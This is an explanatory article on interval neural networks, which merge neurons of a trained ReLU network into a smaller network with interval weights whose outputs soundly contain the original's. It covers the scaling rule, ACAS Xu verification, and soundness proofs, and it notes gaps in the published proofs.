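# Interval neural networks as sound abstractions of trained networks

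## What an interval neural network is and what it is used for

An interval neural network (INN) is a neural network whose weights and biases are intervals, such as [−1, 1], instead of single numbers. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of systems, use INNs to check large trained networks. They start with a trained network, called the concrete network, and build an INN with fewer neurons whose possible outputs include every output of the concrete network. If they can prove that no output of the INN is dangerous, then no output of the concrete network is dangerous either. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) introduced this technique.

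### Networks and their output ranges

A feed-forward network arranges its neurons in layers: an input layer, some hidden layers and an output layer. Each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. A neuron multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, the step from old values v to new values v′ is

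v′ = ReLU(Wv + b).

Training fixes the weights and biases, and from then on the network is an ordinary function from inputs to outputs.

Testing cannot cover every input to such a function, because the inputs are real numbers and there are always more between the ones tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a faulty output on an untested input.

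The output range problem is to find, for a given set of inputs, a lower and an upper bound on each output neuron that hold for every input in the set. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists two uses. Bounds on a classifier's scores can prove that small changes to an image do not change its label, and bounds on a controller's commands can help prove that the machine it steers stays safe. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal had the second use in mind. The problem is still studied under the name range verification, for instance in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026).

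The output range gives less information than the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from the given inputs. Suppose two outputs are always equal and both run from 0 to 1. The reachable set is then a diagonal line, while the two ranges together describe a full square. This difference can matter for a requirement that compares two outputs, but it doesn't matter for one like "the steering command never exceeds 10 degrees".

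### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron is either active, when it outputs its sum, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once each neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, and a standard linear program finds its extreme outputs quickly. But Katz and colleagues point out that a naive solver may have to split a problem with n ReLU neurons into 2ⁿ sub-problems, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good solvers usually avoid most of this splitting, but no known method always avoids it.

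There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues stated that verifying simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the input. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in their proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

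Their construction turns 3SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network's maximum output. 3SAT asks whether a logical formula can be satisfied when it is made of clauses that each require at least one of three variables or negated variables to be true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each variable x, two ReLU neurons together add |x − ½| to the output, a term that reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, one more neuron subtracts 1 if all three of its terms are false and nothing if at least one is true. With n variables, the output can never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. An algorithm that could always compute the maximum output quickly could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

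Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons is capped at a constant, so it makes sense to reduce the number of neurons, as an INN does. However, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard even to approximate a ReLU network's maximum output within any constant factor. Unless P = NP, no method that runs in polynomial time on every network can guarantee bounds within a constant factor of the true maximum. A small INN may give good bounds on a particular network, but there is no reason to expect it to do so on all of them.

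### Settling for a larger set

An over-approximation is a set, or a network, that contains every behaviour of the original and possibly others. It can be simpler to describe than the original. If all of its behaviours satisfy a property, then so do all of the original's, but a violation may come from a behaviour that the original does not have.

Suppose an analyst wants to show that a controller never produces an output in some unsafe region, and has computed a set that contains the controller's reachable set. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, the controller cannot produce an unsafe output. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may include outputs that the controller really produces or consist entirely of outputs added by the approximation. In the latter case, the apparent violation is called a spurious counterexample. The textbook *Introduction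 to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes the same distinction for approximate methods in general, which can prove correctness but leave the question open when a proof attempt fails.

A failed attempt is still useful if it points to a particular input, because running the concrete network on that input takes very little compute. If the output is unsafe, the violation is real; otherwise, the check shows only that this one alarm was false.

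All of this depends on the larger set containing the smaller one. This guarantee, called soundness, distinguishes an INN from ordinary compression. Many methods shrink a network so that it behaves almost like the original on typical inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) note in *Abstract Neural Networks* that most of these methods do not guarantee that a property of the small network also holds for the large one.

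### Intervals on the weights

An interval neural network (INN) has the same layered structure as an ordinary network, but each weight and bias is an interval instead of a single number. Picking one number from each interval gives an ordinary network, called an instantiation. The output of the INN on an input v is the set of all outputs that its instantiations produce on v. If every interval contains only one number, the INN is an ordinary network and its output set has one member.

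Sotoudeh and Thakur give a small example network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output, no biases and no ReLU at the output.

| Neuron | Weight on its first incoming value | Weight on its second incoming value |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Second hidden neuron | [−3, −2] | [1, 2] |
| Output neuron | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

For the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron adds a number from [−1, 1] to a number from [0, 2]. The sum lies in [−1, 3], so the value after the ReLU lies in [0, 3]. The second hidden neuron adds a number from [−3, −2] to one from [1, 2]. That sum lies in [−2, 0], so the ReLU always returns zero. The output neuron multiplies the first neuron's value by a number from [0, 1] and receives zero from the second, so the output set is [0, 3].

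One instantiation has hidden weights 0 and 2 for the first neuron, −2.5 and 1.5 for the second, and output weights 0.5 and 1. On input (1, 1), its hidden values are 2 and 0, and its output is 1. If the INN over-approximates a concrete network, it can be used to prove that the network's output on (1, 1) is below 4. It can't be used to prove that the output is below 2, because some instantiations reach 3, even though the concrete network may well output 1 and be safe.

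Formally, an INN over-approximates a concrete network if, for every input, the concrete network's output belongs to the INN's output set. This means that for each input, some instantiation of the INN produces the same output as the concrete network, but different inputs may require different instantiations. The concrete network therefore need not itself be an instantiation, and it cannot be one when the INN has fewer neurons.

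The intervals come from the concrete network's weights. When several neurons are merged into one, the weights on their connections are replaced by their interval hull, the smallest interval that contains them all (with a scaling factor that the next section derives). The hull of 7, 10, 8 and 11 is [7, 11]. Taking hulls loses information. For example, if a pair of weights was either (1, 0) or (0, 1), both hulls are [0, 1], so the INN also admits (0, 0) and (1, 1), which never occurred.

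Interval neural networks (INNs) are easy to confuse with interval analysis, or interval bound propagation, which is another common way of using intervals in verification. Interval analysis leaves the network unchanged and puts the intervals on the neurons' values. The analyst starts with an interval for each input and computes the resulting intervals layer by layer. The final intervals contain every output the network can produce from those inputs, as *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) sets out for networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic. Both methods over-approximate, but only the INN has fewer neurons than the original network.

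Interval propagation and INNs also lose precision in different places. A toy network with one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), outputs their sum, which is |x|. For inputs between −1 and 1, the true output range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives each hidden neuron the interval [0, 1] and the output [0, 2], because it does not account for the two neurons never being active together. An INN that merges them into one neuron, with incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weight 2, also gives [0, 2]. At the single input x = 1, propagation returns exactly 1, but the INN still returns [0, 2] because its uncertainty comes from the weights, which narrowing the input does not change.

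An interval neural network is still a network, and Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal note that other techniques, including ones that propagate sets of values, could compute its output range. They used a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

"Interval neural network" is also an older name, still in use, for a model that uses intervals to express uncertainty about data or predictions. *Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning*, by Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues, uses the term this way for clinical AI. It applies intervals to neuron activations, and its network is not an abstraction of a larger one.

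### The ACAS Xu networks

Most experiments with INNs use networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, the original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

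Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all. Its five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

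Some of the safety requirements are directly about output ranges. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower, so an upper bound below that threshold proves it. Others compare scores, such as the requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead in certain positions. Separate ranges for each score prove this requirement only if the whole range for "clear of conflict" lies above the whole range for some other advice.

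These networks were hard to verify when work on INNs began. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, needed about 110 hours in total to check the threshold requirement on 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other 4. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal report that the commercial solver Gurobi did not return a result on an unabstracted ACAS Xu network, and this was much of their argument for shrinking the network first.

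The ACAS Xu networks remain a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists them in the regular track with 186 problem instances and a total time budget of six hours, a little under two minutes per instance. But each has about 13,000 parameters, far fewer than many of the competition's other networks, the largest of which is an image classifier with 138 million. Good results on ACAS Xu therefore don't show that an abstraction works on networks of that size.

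## Merging neurons and setting the interval weights

Building an INN from a concrete network requires choosing which neurons to merge and which intervals to put on the merged neurons' connections. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal give a fixed rule for the intervals and leave the choice of neurons to the user. The rule includes a multiplication that is easy to overlook, and without it the INN's output interval can fail to contain the concrete network's output.

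### The procedure

1. Divide the neurons of each hidden layer into groups. This division is the partition. Every neuron belongs to exactly one group, a group may contain a single neuron, and no group spans two layers.
2. Leave the input and output neurons unmerged, each in a group of its own.
3. Replace each group with one abstract neuron. For every pair of groups in consecutive layers, take the interval hull of all the weights on connections from the first group to the second, and multiply both ends by the number of neurons in the first group (the source group).
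4. Give each abstract neuron the interval hull of its members' biases.

In symbols, let A be a group in one layer and B a group in the next. Write |A| for the number of neurons in A, w(a, b) for the weight on the connection from neuron a to neuron b, and β(b) for the bias of b. The abstract weight and the abstract bias are

ŵ(A, B) = [ |A| · min w(a, b), |A| · max w(a, b) ]

β̂(B) = [ min β(b), max β(b) ],

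where the minimum and maximum run over all a in A and all b in B. The rule also works on a network whose weights are already intervals. In that case the minimum runs over the lower ends and the maximum over the upper ends, so an analyst can merge the neurons of an INN again to make it smaller still.

The second step exists because safety requirements refer to particular inputs and outputs. If an INN for ACAS Xu had a single abstract neuron for the scores of "clear of conflict" and "strong left", it would have only one value for both, making it useless for checking a requirement that compares them. An INN for ACAS Xu therefore keeps all five inputs and all five outputs, and only its hidden layers shrink.

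### Why the hull must be scaled

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use a very small network to show why the multiplication is needed. The network has one input, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases, and every weight is 1. When the input is 1, each hidden neuron has the value 1, so the output is 1 + 1 = 2.

When the two hidden neurons are merged, the hulls of their incoming and outgoing weights are both [1, 1]. With these plain hulls, the abstract neuron has the value 1 on input 1, and since neither interval has any width, the small network can only output 1. An analyst could use it to "prove" the false claim that the original network's output stays below 1.5. With the multiplication, the outgoing weight becomes 2 · [1, 1] = [2, 2], and the output is 2, the correct value.

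The error from leaving out the factor grows with depth. Suppose a network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, as in ACAS Xu, but has one input, one output and every weight equal to 1. On input 1, its output is 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion. If each hidden layer is merged into one neuron using plain hulls, the output is 1.

Only the size of the source group enters the formula. An abstract neuron stands for a typical member of its group, so its own value should be about as large as one member's value, however many members there are. But the next layer receives a contribution from every member, and the abstract neuron has to make up for all of them. (The next section proves that the factor |A| is always enough for this.)

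The biases need no factor. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave biases out of their definitions and rely on a standard transformation that adds one constant-valued neuron to each layer. A bias is then a weight on the connection from that neuron. If the extra neuron stays in a group of its own, its group size is 1, so the formula for weights reduces to the formula for biases.

### Groups on both sides of a connection

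When both ends of a connection belong to merged groups, the hull covers every weight between the two groups. In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's main example, two neurons in one hidden layer feed two neurons in the next. The weights into the first target neuron are 7 and 10, and those into the second are 8 and 11, so the hull of all four is [7, 11]. The source group has two neurons, so the hull is multiplied by 2 to give the abstract weight [14, 22].

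They also split this calculation into two steps, which their proof uses later. Merging only the source neurons gives the first target neuron the interval 2 · [7, 10] = [14, 20] and the second 2 · [8, 11] = [16, 22]. Merging the target neurons then takes the hull of these two intervals without further scaling, which again gives [14, 22].

If both source neurons have the same value v, the first target neuron in the concrete network receives 17v and the second receives 19v. The INN allows anything from 14v to 22v.

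Weights of opposite sign make the difference much larger. Sotoudeh and Thakur use an example in which three neurons feed three others with these weights:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 | From neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| To neuron 2 | 4 | −5 | 6 |
| To neuron 3 | 7 | −8 | 9 |

They merge source neurons 1 and 2, and they merge target neurons 1 and 3. The interval rule turns the nine weights into four intervals:

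| | From the group of neurons 1 and 2 | From neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| To the group of neurons 1 and 3 | [−16, 14] | [3, 9] |
| To neuron 2 | [−10, 8] | [6, 6] |

The weight between the two unmerged neurons is still exactly 6. The top left interval is [−8, 7], the hull of the weights 1, −2, 7 and −8. In the concrete network, the contributions of source neurons 1 and 2 almost cancel. If both have the value v, every target neuron receives −v from them. The INN allows anything from −16v to 14v for the merged target, because the hull doesn't record which positive weight was paired with which negative one.

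### A network with three outputs

A slightly richer example, also from Sotoudeh and Thakur, is small enough to follow by hand through the later sections. The concrete network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons, three outputs and no biases. There is no ReLU at the outputs. Its hidden weights are 1 and −1, so

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x),

and its outputs are

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁, y₃ = h₂.

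The first output is |x|, the function from the toy network in the previous section. The second output is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the third is −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. On input 1 the outputs are (1, 1, 0), and on input −1 they are (1, 0, 1).

The only possible merge puts the two hidden neurons into one group. The input is unmerged, so the incoming weight is the unscaled hull of 1 and −1. The hull of the outgoing weights must be multiplied by 2.

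| Connection | Concrete weights | Hull | Weight in the INN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden neuron | 1 and −1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Hidden neuron to y₁ | 1 and 1 | [1, 1] | [2, 2] |
| Hidden neuron to y₂ | 1 and 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Hidden neuron to y₃ | 0 and 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

On input 1, the instantiation with hidden weight 0.5 and output weights 2, 2 and 0 gives the correct outputs (1, 1, 0). On input −1, the instantiation with hidden weight −0.5 and output weights 2, 0 and 2 gives (1, 0, 1). Neither hidden weight occurs in the concrete network. The INN needs such in-between values, which is one reason to use intervals rather than just a list of the original weights.

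For inputs between −1 and 1, the INN gives y₁ the range [0, 2] instead of the true [0, 1], as it did for the toy network. The same happens to y₂ and y₃, because the hidden value can be anything from 0 to 1 and their weights go up to 2.

The INN also loses some of the relations between the outputs. In the concrete network, y₁ always equals y₂ + y₃, but the INN allows the outputs (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). It still guarantees that y₂ is never larger than y₁, because all three outputs come from the same non-negative hidden value, and the weight to y₁ is exactly 2 while the weight to y₂ is at most 2. The separate ranges of y₁ and y₂ don't show this relation, since both are [0, 2].

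In this network, all the extra width in the ranges comes from the factor 2. The two hidden neurons are never active together, so the plain hulls would already contain every true output and would give the exact range [0, 1] for each one. But the formula uses only the weights, so it must allow for the case where every neuron in a group is active at once.

### Merging in stages

An analyst can build an INN in stages by merging a few neurons, checking whether the result is small enough, and merging more if it isn't. The INN is sound after every stage, but with scaled weights, its final intervals can depend on the order of the merges.

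Suppose three hidden neurons each have an outgoing weight of 1 to the same output. Merging all three at once gives the weight 3 · [1, 1] = [3, 3]. Merging only two of them first gives a neuron with the weight 2 · [1, 1] = [2, 2], while the third neuron keeps its weight of 1. Merging these two neurons then takes the hull of their weights, [1, 2], and multiplies it by 2 to give [2, 4]. Both procedures produce the same final partition, but merging in two steps replaces the exact weight 3 with the interval [2, 4].

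The problem is that the second merge treats the two neurons equally, although one already represents two. This gets worse with more stages, and merging k such neurons one at a time gives the interval [2, 2ᵏ⁻¹]. For a layer of 50 neurons, the upper end is about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, while a single merge gives exactly 50. If every stage joins groups of equal size, however, the staged result always matches the single merge.

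Merging in stages can also produce a narrower interval. With outgoing weights of 1, 1 and 10, a single merge gives 3 · [1, 10] = [3, 30]. Merging the two neurons with weight 1 first gives a weight of 2, and adding the third gives 2 · [2, 10] = [4, 20]. The problem with merging in stages is that the partition no longer determines the INN, so two analysts who choose the same groups can get different output ranges.

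### Storing the group size on the neuron

Lal and Prabhakar (2023), in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, remove this dependence on order. Their version, the annotated interval neural network, keeps the plain hull as the weight and stores the size of the group on the abstract neuron as a separate whole number. The multiplication happens only when someone computes the network's output. A neuron in the next layer then has the value

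v′ = σ( Σ L(s) · w(s) · v(s) + β ),

where σ is the activation function, the sum runs over the neurons s of the previous layer, v(s) is the value of s, L(s) is its stored group size, and w(s) and β are numbers picked from the weight and bias intervals. In the concrete network every stored size is 1, and the formula is the ordinary one.

When neurons merge, their stored sizes add up, and the new weights and biases are the hulls of the old ones. For the three neurons with an outgoing weight of 1, the two methods compare as follows:

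| | Scaled weights | Stored group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| All three merged at once | weight [3, 3] | weight [1, 1], size 3 |
| First two merged | weights [2, 2] and [1, 1] | weight [1, 1] with size 2, and weight [1, 1] with size 1 |
| Third neuron added | weight [2, 4] | weight [1, 1], size 3 |

With stored sizes, both routes end with the weight [1, 1] and the size 3, which together contribute exactly three times the neuron's value. The same holds for any sequence of merges, because repeatedly taking hulls gives the hull of all the original weights, and adding the group sizes gives the total number of original neurons. Neither result depends on the order of the merges, so each partition has exactly one annotated INN.

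The change does not affect the result if an analyst merges everything in one step, because multiplying the hull by the group size in advance allows the same outputs as multiplying later. In the three-output network, the annotated version has a hidden neuron of size 2, output weights [1, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 1], and the same output sets as before. An analyst who keeps the concrete network could also avoid the problem by rebuilding the INN from it after every change to the partition.

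The annotated INN is not always the most precise. For outgoing weights 1, 1 and 10, it has the weight [1, 10] and the size 3, which amounts to [3, 30], while the right sequence of scaled merges gives the narrower interval [4, 20]. Its advantage is predictability, which Lal and Prabhakar wanted for refinement, where an analyst moves between coarser and finer partitions and needs to know that any change in the result comes from the partition.

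They also require merged neurons to have the same activation function, since their networks may mix several within a layer. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal don't need this restriction because they consider only ReLU networks.

### What the construction costs

Each weight of the concrete network belongs to exactly one pair of groups, so a program can compute the intervals by reading every weight once and tracking the smallest and largest value for each pair. This takes very little computation for a network the size of ACAS Xu. In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's experiments, the construction time rose only gradually with the number of abstract neurons, and solving the resulting optimisation problem was the slowest part of the analysis.

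Merging takes this little computation because it uses intervals. Sotoudeh and Thakur's more general algorithm, which also handles other kinds of weight sets, goes through every way of picking one representative neuron from each group. They prove that this finite list is enough for intervals and many other sets, but it can be very long. Between two layers of 50 neurons, each merged into 25 pairs, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Intervals don't require listing them, because the smallest and largest of the four weights between two pairs are enough to determine the interval.

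The finished INN needs two numbers for each connection, a lower and an upper bound on the weight. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar (2023), in *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, write these bounds as two weight matrices for each layer. If two neighbouring layers have 50 neurons each, merging the neurons in pairs reduces the 2,500 weights between the layers to 625 intervals, or 1,250 numbers. Larger groups reduce the count further, because the number of connections is divided by the product of the group sizes in the two layers.

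### Which neurons to merge

The procedure gives a sound INN for every partition, but it does not determine which partition to use. Trying them all is impossible, since there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to divide a single layer of 50 neurons into groups. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal chose their partitions at random and found that partitions of the same size could give upper bounds that differed by a factor of 2. Lal and Prabhakar used groups of fixed size in their ACAS Xu experiments, first eight neurons, then four, then two.

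Layers can shrink by different amounts. *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro, 2022) compares several abstractions of a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The reduced networks keep 9 ReLU neurons in the first layer and 55 in the second.

The formula suggests that neurons in a good group have similar incoming weights and similar outgoing weights. Manino and colleagues describe the method as merging neurons with similar weights, which give narrow hulls, but similarity on only one side is not enough. In the three-output network, the two hidden neurons have the same outgoing weight to y₁ but opposite incoming weights, so the INN's range for y₁ is still twice as wide as the true one.

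Merging can lose precision even when two neurons are identical. Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights and biases, so they always have the same value v, and their outgoing weights to some neuron are 0 and 2. Together they contribute 2v, so a single neuron with outgoing weight 2 could replace them exactly. The formula instead gives the merged neuron the outgoing weight 2 · [0, 2] = [0, 4]. It would therefore make sense to look for such duplicates before building an INN and merge them exactly by adding their outgoing weights.

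Each hull covers the weights between two groups in neighbouring layers, so its width also depends on the grouping in both layers. In the example with the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, merging only the source neurons gives two intervals of width 6, and merging the target neurons as well gives one of width 8. A grouping that works well for one layer may therefore work less well if the next layer's grouping changes.

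Neurons can also be merged based on their values instead of their weights. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's output and finds neurons whose outputs stay within a small tolerance of a common value. It replaces them with one neuron that has that constant value, and accounts for the approximation error in the next layer's biases. This can merge neurons with very different weights, as long as they behave alike on the inputs of interest. However, the bounds hold only for a given set of inputs, so the reduced network is valid only for that set. The weights of an INN do not depend on any input set, so an analyst can build it once and use it for every requirement on the same network.

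## Proving that the abstraction contains a ReLU network

The interval rule is useful only if the INN it produces really contains the concrete network's behaviour. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal proved that it does for ReLU networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur later gave a second proof based on group averages. In the second version, the theorem is:

If an analyst applies the interval rule to a concrete ReLU network without merging its input or output neurons, then for every input v, the resulting INN has an instantiation that gives the same output on v as the concrete network.

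The theorem holds for every partition of the hidden layers and for all real inputs. For any set of inputs, the INN's reachable set therefore contains the concrete network's, so any bound on the INN's outputs also holds for the concrete network's outputs.

### The instantiation can change with the input

The theorem allows a different instantiation for each input, and often no single instantiation works for all of them. In the three-output network from the previous section, the instantiation for input 1 is correct on all positive inputs, and the one for input −1 is correct on zero and all negative inputs.

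No single instantiation is correct on both 1 and −1. If its hidden weight is zero or positive, the hidden neuron outputs zero on input −1, and if the weight is negative, the neuron outputs zero on input 1. Either way, y₁ is 0 on at least one of the two inputs, but in the concrete network it is 1 on both.

This matters for requirements that compare outputs on two different inputs. An analyst who checked the instantiations one at a time would find that none makes y₁ positive on both 1 and −1, although the concrete network does. To apply the theorem to such a requirement, the analyst has to allow a different instantiation for each input. The ACAS Xu requirements described earlier concern one input at a time, so they don't raise this problem.

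### What the value of an abstract neuron stands for

The hidden layers of the two networks have different sizes, so a proof can't compare them neuron by neuron. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal call their proof "rather involved" for this reason. Both proofs rely on the mean of a group's values. If the neurons a in a group A have the values v(a), their mean is

m(A) = (1/|A|) · Σ v(a).

The abstract neuron's value must be the mean of the group's values because of the scaling factor in the interval rule. If every outgoing weight of the group is 1, the INN's weight is exactly |A|, and only the mean multiplied by |A| gives the correct total.

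The proof shows that if every abstract neuron in one layer has the mean value of its group, then some choice of weights and biases from the INN's intervals gives every abstract neuron in the next layer the mean value of its own group.

### The proof

A group A contributes Σ w(a, b) · v(a) to a neuron b in the next layer of the concrete network. The first claim is that this sum equals c · m(A) for some number c in the scaled hull.

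The values v(a) come out of ReLUs, so none of them is negative. Let w_min and w_max be the smallest and largest weights from A to b. Each product w(a, b) · v(a) then lies between w_min · v(a) and w_max · v(a). The group's values add up to |A| · m(A), so adding these inequalities over the group gives

|A| · w_min · m(A) ≤ Σ w(a, b) · v(a) ≤ |A| · w_max · m(A).

If m(A) is positive, dividing by it shows that c = Σ w(a, b) · v(a) / m(A) lies between |A| · w_min and |A| · w_max. If m(A) is zero, every value in the group is zero, so the sum is zero and any c works.

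The number c is |A| times a weighted average of the weights, where each neuron in the group counts in proportion to its value.

The second part of the proof deals with the ReLU. Let B be a group in the next layer. Each neuron b in B adds its bias to everything it receives, giving a sum s(b), and outputs ReLU(s(b)). The abstract neuron for B should output the mean of these outputs, m(B), so its sum t must satisfy ReLU(t) = m(B). Such a t exists between the lowest and highest s(b), because ReLU is continuous and m(B) lies between the lowest and highest outputs. If m(B) is positive, t is m(B). If m(B) is zero, every neuron in the group outputs zero, and t can be the lowest s(b).

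The mean of the sums would not work here. For sums of 1 and −1 it is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0, but the mean of the two outputs is 0.5. (Anyone following Sotoudeh and Thakur's original should know that their proof of this step prints the mean of the sums in one formula where their definition correctly has the mean of the outputs.)

It remains to find weights that produce t. Let b₁ be the neuron in B with the lowest sum and b₂ the one with the highest. Since t lies between the two sums, it is a blend of them:

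t = (1 − λ) · s(b₁) + λ · s(b₂), for some λ between 0 and 1.

By the first claim, each source group A has a number c₁ that works for b₁ and a number c₂ that works for b₂. Both lie in the INN's interval for the connection from A to B, because that interval covers all weights between the two groups. The blend (1 − λ) · c₁ + λ · c₂ therefore lies in the interval too, and it becomes the instantiation's weight. The same blend of the two biases lies in the bias interval. With these choices, the abstract neuron's sum is t and its output is m(B). Each abstract neuron can use its own λ, because an INN allows any combination of numbers from its intervals.

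Chaining the layers completes the proof. The input neurons are unmerged, so each group's mean is the input. Inputs such as angles can be negative, and the first claim doesn't cover negative values. But a group of one neuron doesn't need that claim, because c = w(a, b) works whatever the sign. Each layer then passes the correct means to the next. The output neurons are also unmerged, so their means are the concrete network's outputs. If the output layer has no ReLU, t is the output neuron's sum.

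### The proof with numbers

On input 1, the two hidden neurons of the three-output network have sums 1 and −1, which the ReLU maps to the values 1 and 0. The mean of these values is 0.5, so the abstract neuron's sum must be t = 0.5. Since t is three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, λ = 0.75 and the hidden weight is 0.25 · (−1) + 0.75 · 1 = 0.5.

To get the output weights, divide what each output receives in the concrete network by the mean:

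| Output | Sum in the concrete network | Divided by 0.5 | Interval in the INN |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 1 | 2 | [2, 2] |
| y₂ | 1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 1 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| y₃ | 0 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 0 | 0 | [0, 2] |

Each of the three weights lies in its interval. Multiplying them by the hidden value 0.5 gives the outputs 1, 1 and 0, as in the concrete network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur write this calculation as an algorithm that takes a layer's values and returns the weights of the instantiation. A programmer could use it to test an INN tool by picking random inputs, computing the instantiation for each, and checking that its weights lie in the intervals and its output is correct. The printed algorithm needs to be extended to handle two cases of division by zero. It divides by the sum of a group's values, which is zero whenever all of the group's neurons are inactive, and by the difference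 between the highest and lowest sums in a target group, which is always zero for a group of one. In both cases the numerator is also zero, and any valid blend works.

### The 2019 proof

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's proof tracks a box of possible abstract values, not just the mean. In this box, each abstract neuron can have any value between the lowest and highest values in its group. Their main lemma is that the INN can reach every point of the next layer's box from some point of the current layer's box.

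The proof uses the two steps from the previous section, a left merge of the source neurons followed by a right merge of the target neurons. In that section's example, the weights into one target neuron are 7 and 10, and those into the other are 8 and 11. If the source neurons have the values 1 and 3, the targets receive 7 · 1 + 10 · 3 = 37 and 8 · 1 + 11 · 3 = 41, ignoring biases and other connections.

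The left merge gives the weight intervals [14, 20] and [16, 22]. Multiplying the mean value 2 by the weights 18.5 and 20.5, which lie in these intervals, gives exactly 37 and 41. The paper's Proposition 1 generalizes this step, and Proposition 2 extends it to a whole layer.

After the right merge, one target neuron remains, with the weight interval [14, 22]. This interval contains every weight from 18.5 to 20.5, so the target can take any value in its box, [37, 41]. This is Proposition 3. Its proof uses the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, so it must treat inactive neurons as separate cases. The mean-based proof needs only one point of the box, 39, which the weight 19.5 produces.

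Together, the left and right merges give the main lemma for one layer, and chaining the layers gives the theorem. The boxes for the unmerged inputs and outputs each contain a single point, so the INN can reach the exact concrete output from the exact input.

The mean-based proof is easier to extend because it relies on only two properties of the activation function. The function's outputs must be non-negative, and for any several inputs, some point between the smallest and largest must produce the mean of their outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the second property the weakened intermediate value property, and every continuous function has it.

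The box lemma also implies that an INN admits extra behaviour whenever merged neurons have different values on some input, because the abstract neuron can take every value between them on that input. In the three-output network at input 1, the box for the hidden neuron is [0, 1]. The hidden value can therefore be 1, which makes y₁ equal to 2 instead of the true 1. No choice of intervals allowed by the rule would avoid this.

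### A missing condition in the 2019 proof

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state in Proposition 1 that, for any real values and weights, the weighted sum equals the mean value times some number in the scaled hull. This is false in general. If the values are 1 and −1 and the weights are also 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2. The mean of the values is 0, so multiplying it by any number gives 0, not 2.

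The proof assumes that each value divided by the mean is non-negative, so it also fails when the mean is nonzero but a group contains both positive and negative values. With the values 3 and −1 and the same weights, the weighted sum is 4 and the mean is 1, so the INN would need a weight of 4, but the scaled hull is only [−2, 2]. In the weighted average above, the neurons' shares are 1.5 and −0.5, and an average with a negative share can lie outside the range of the numbers it averages.

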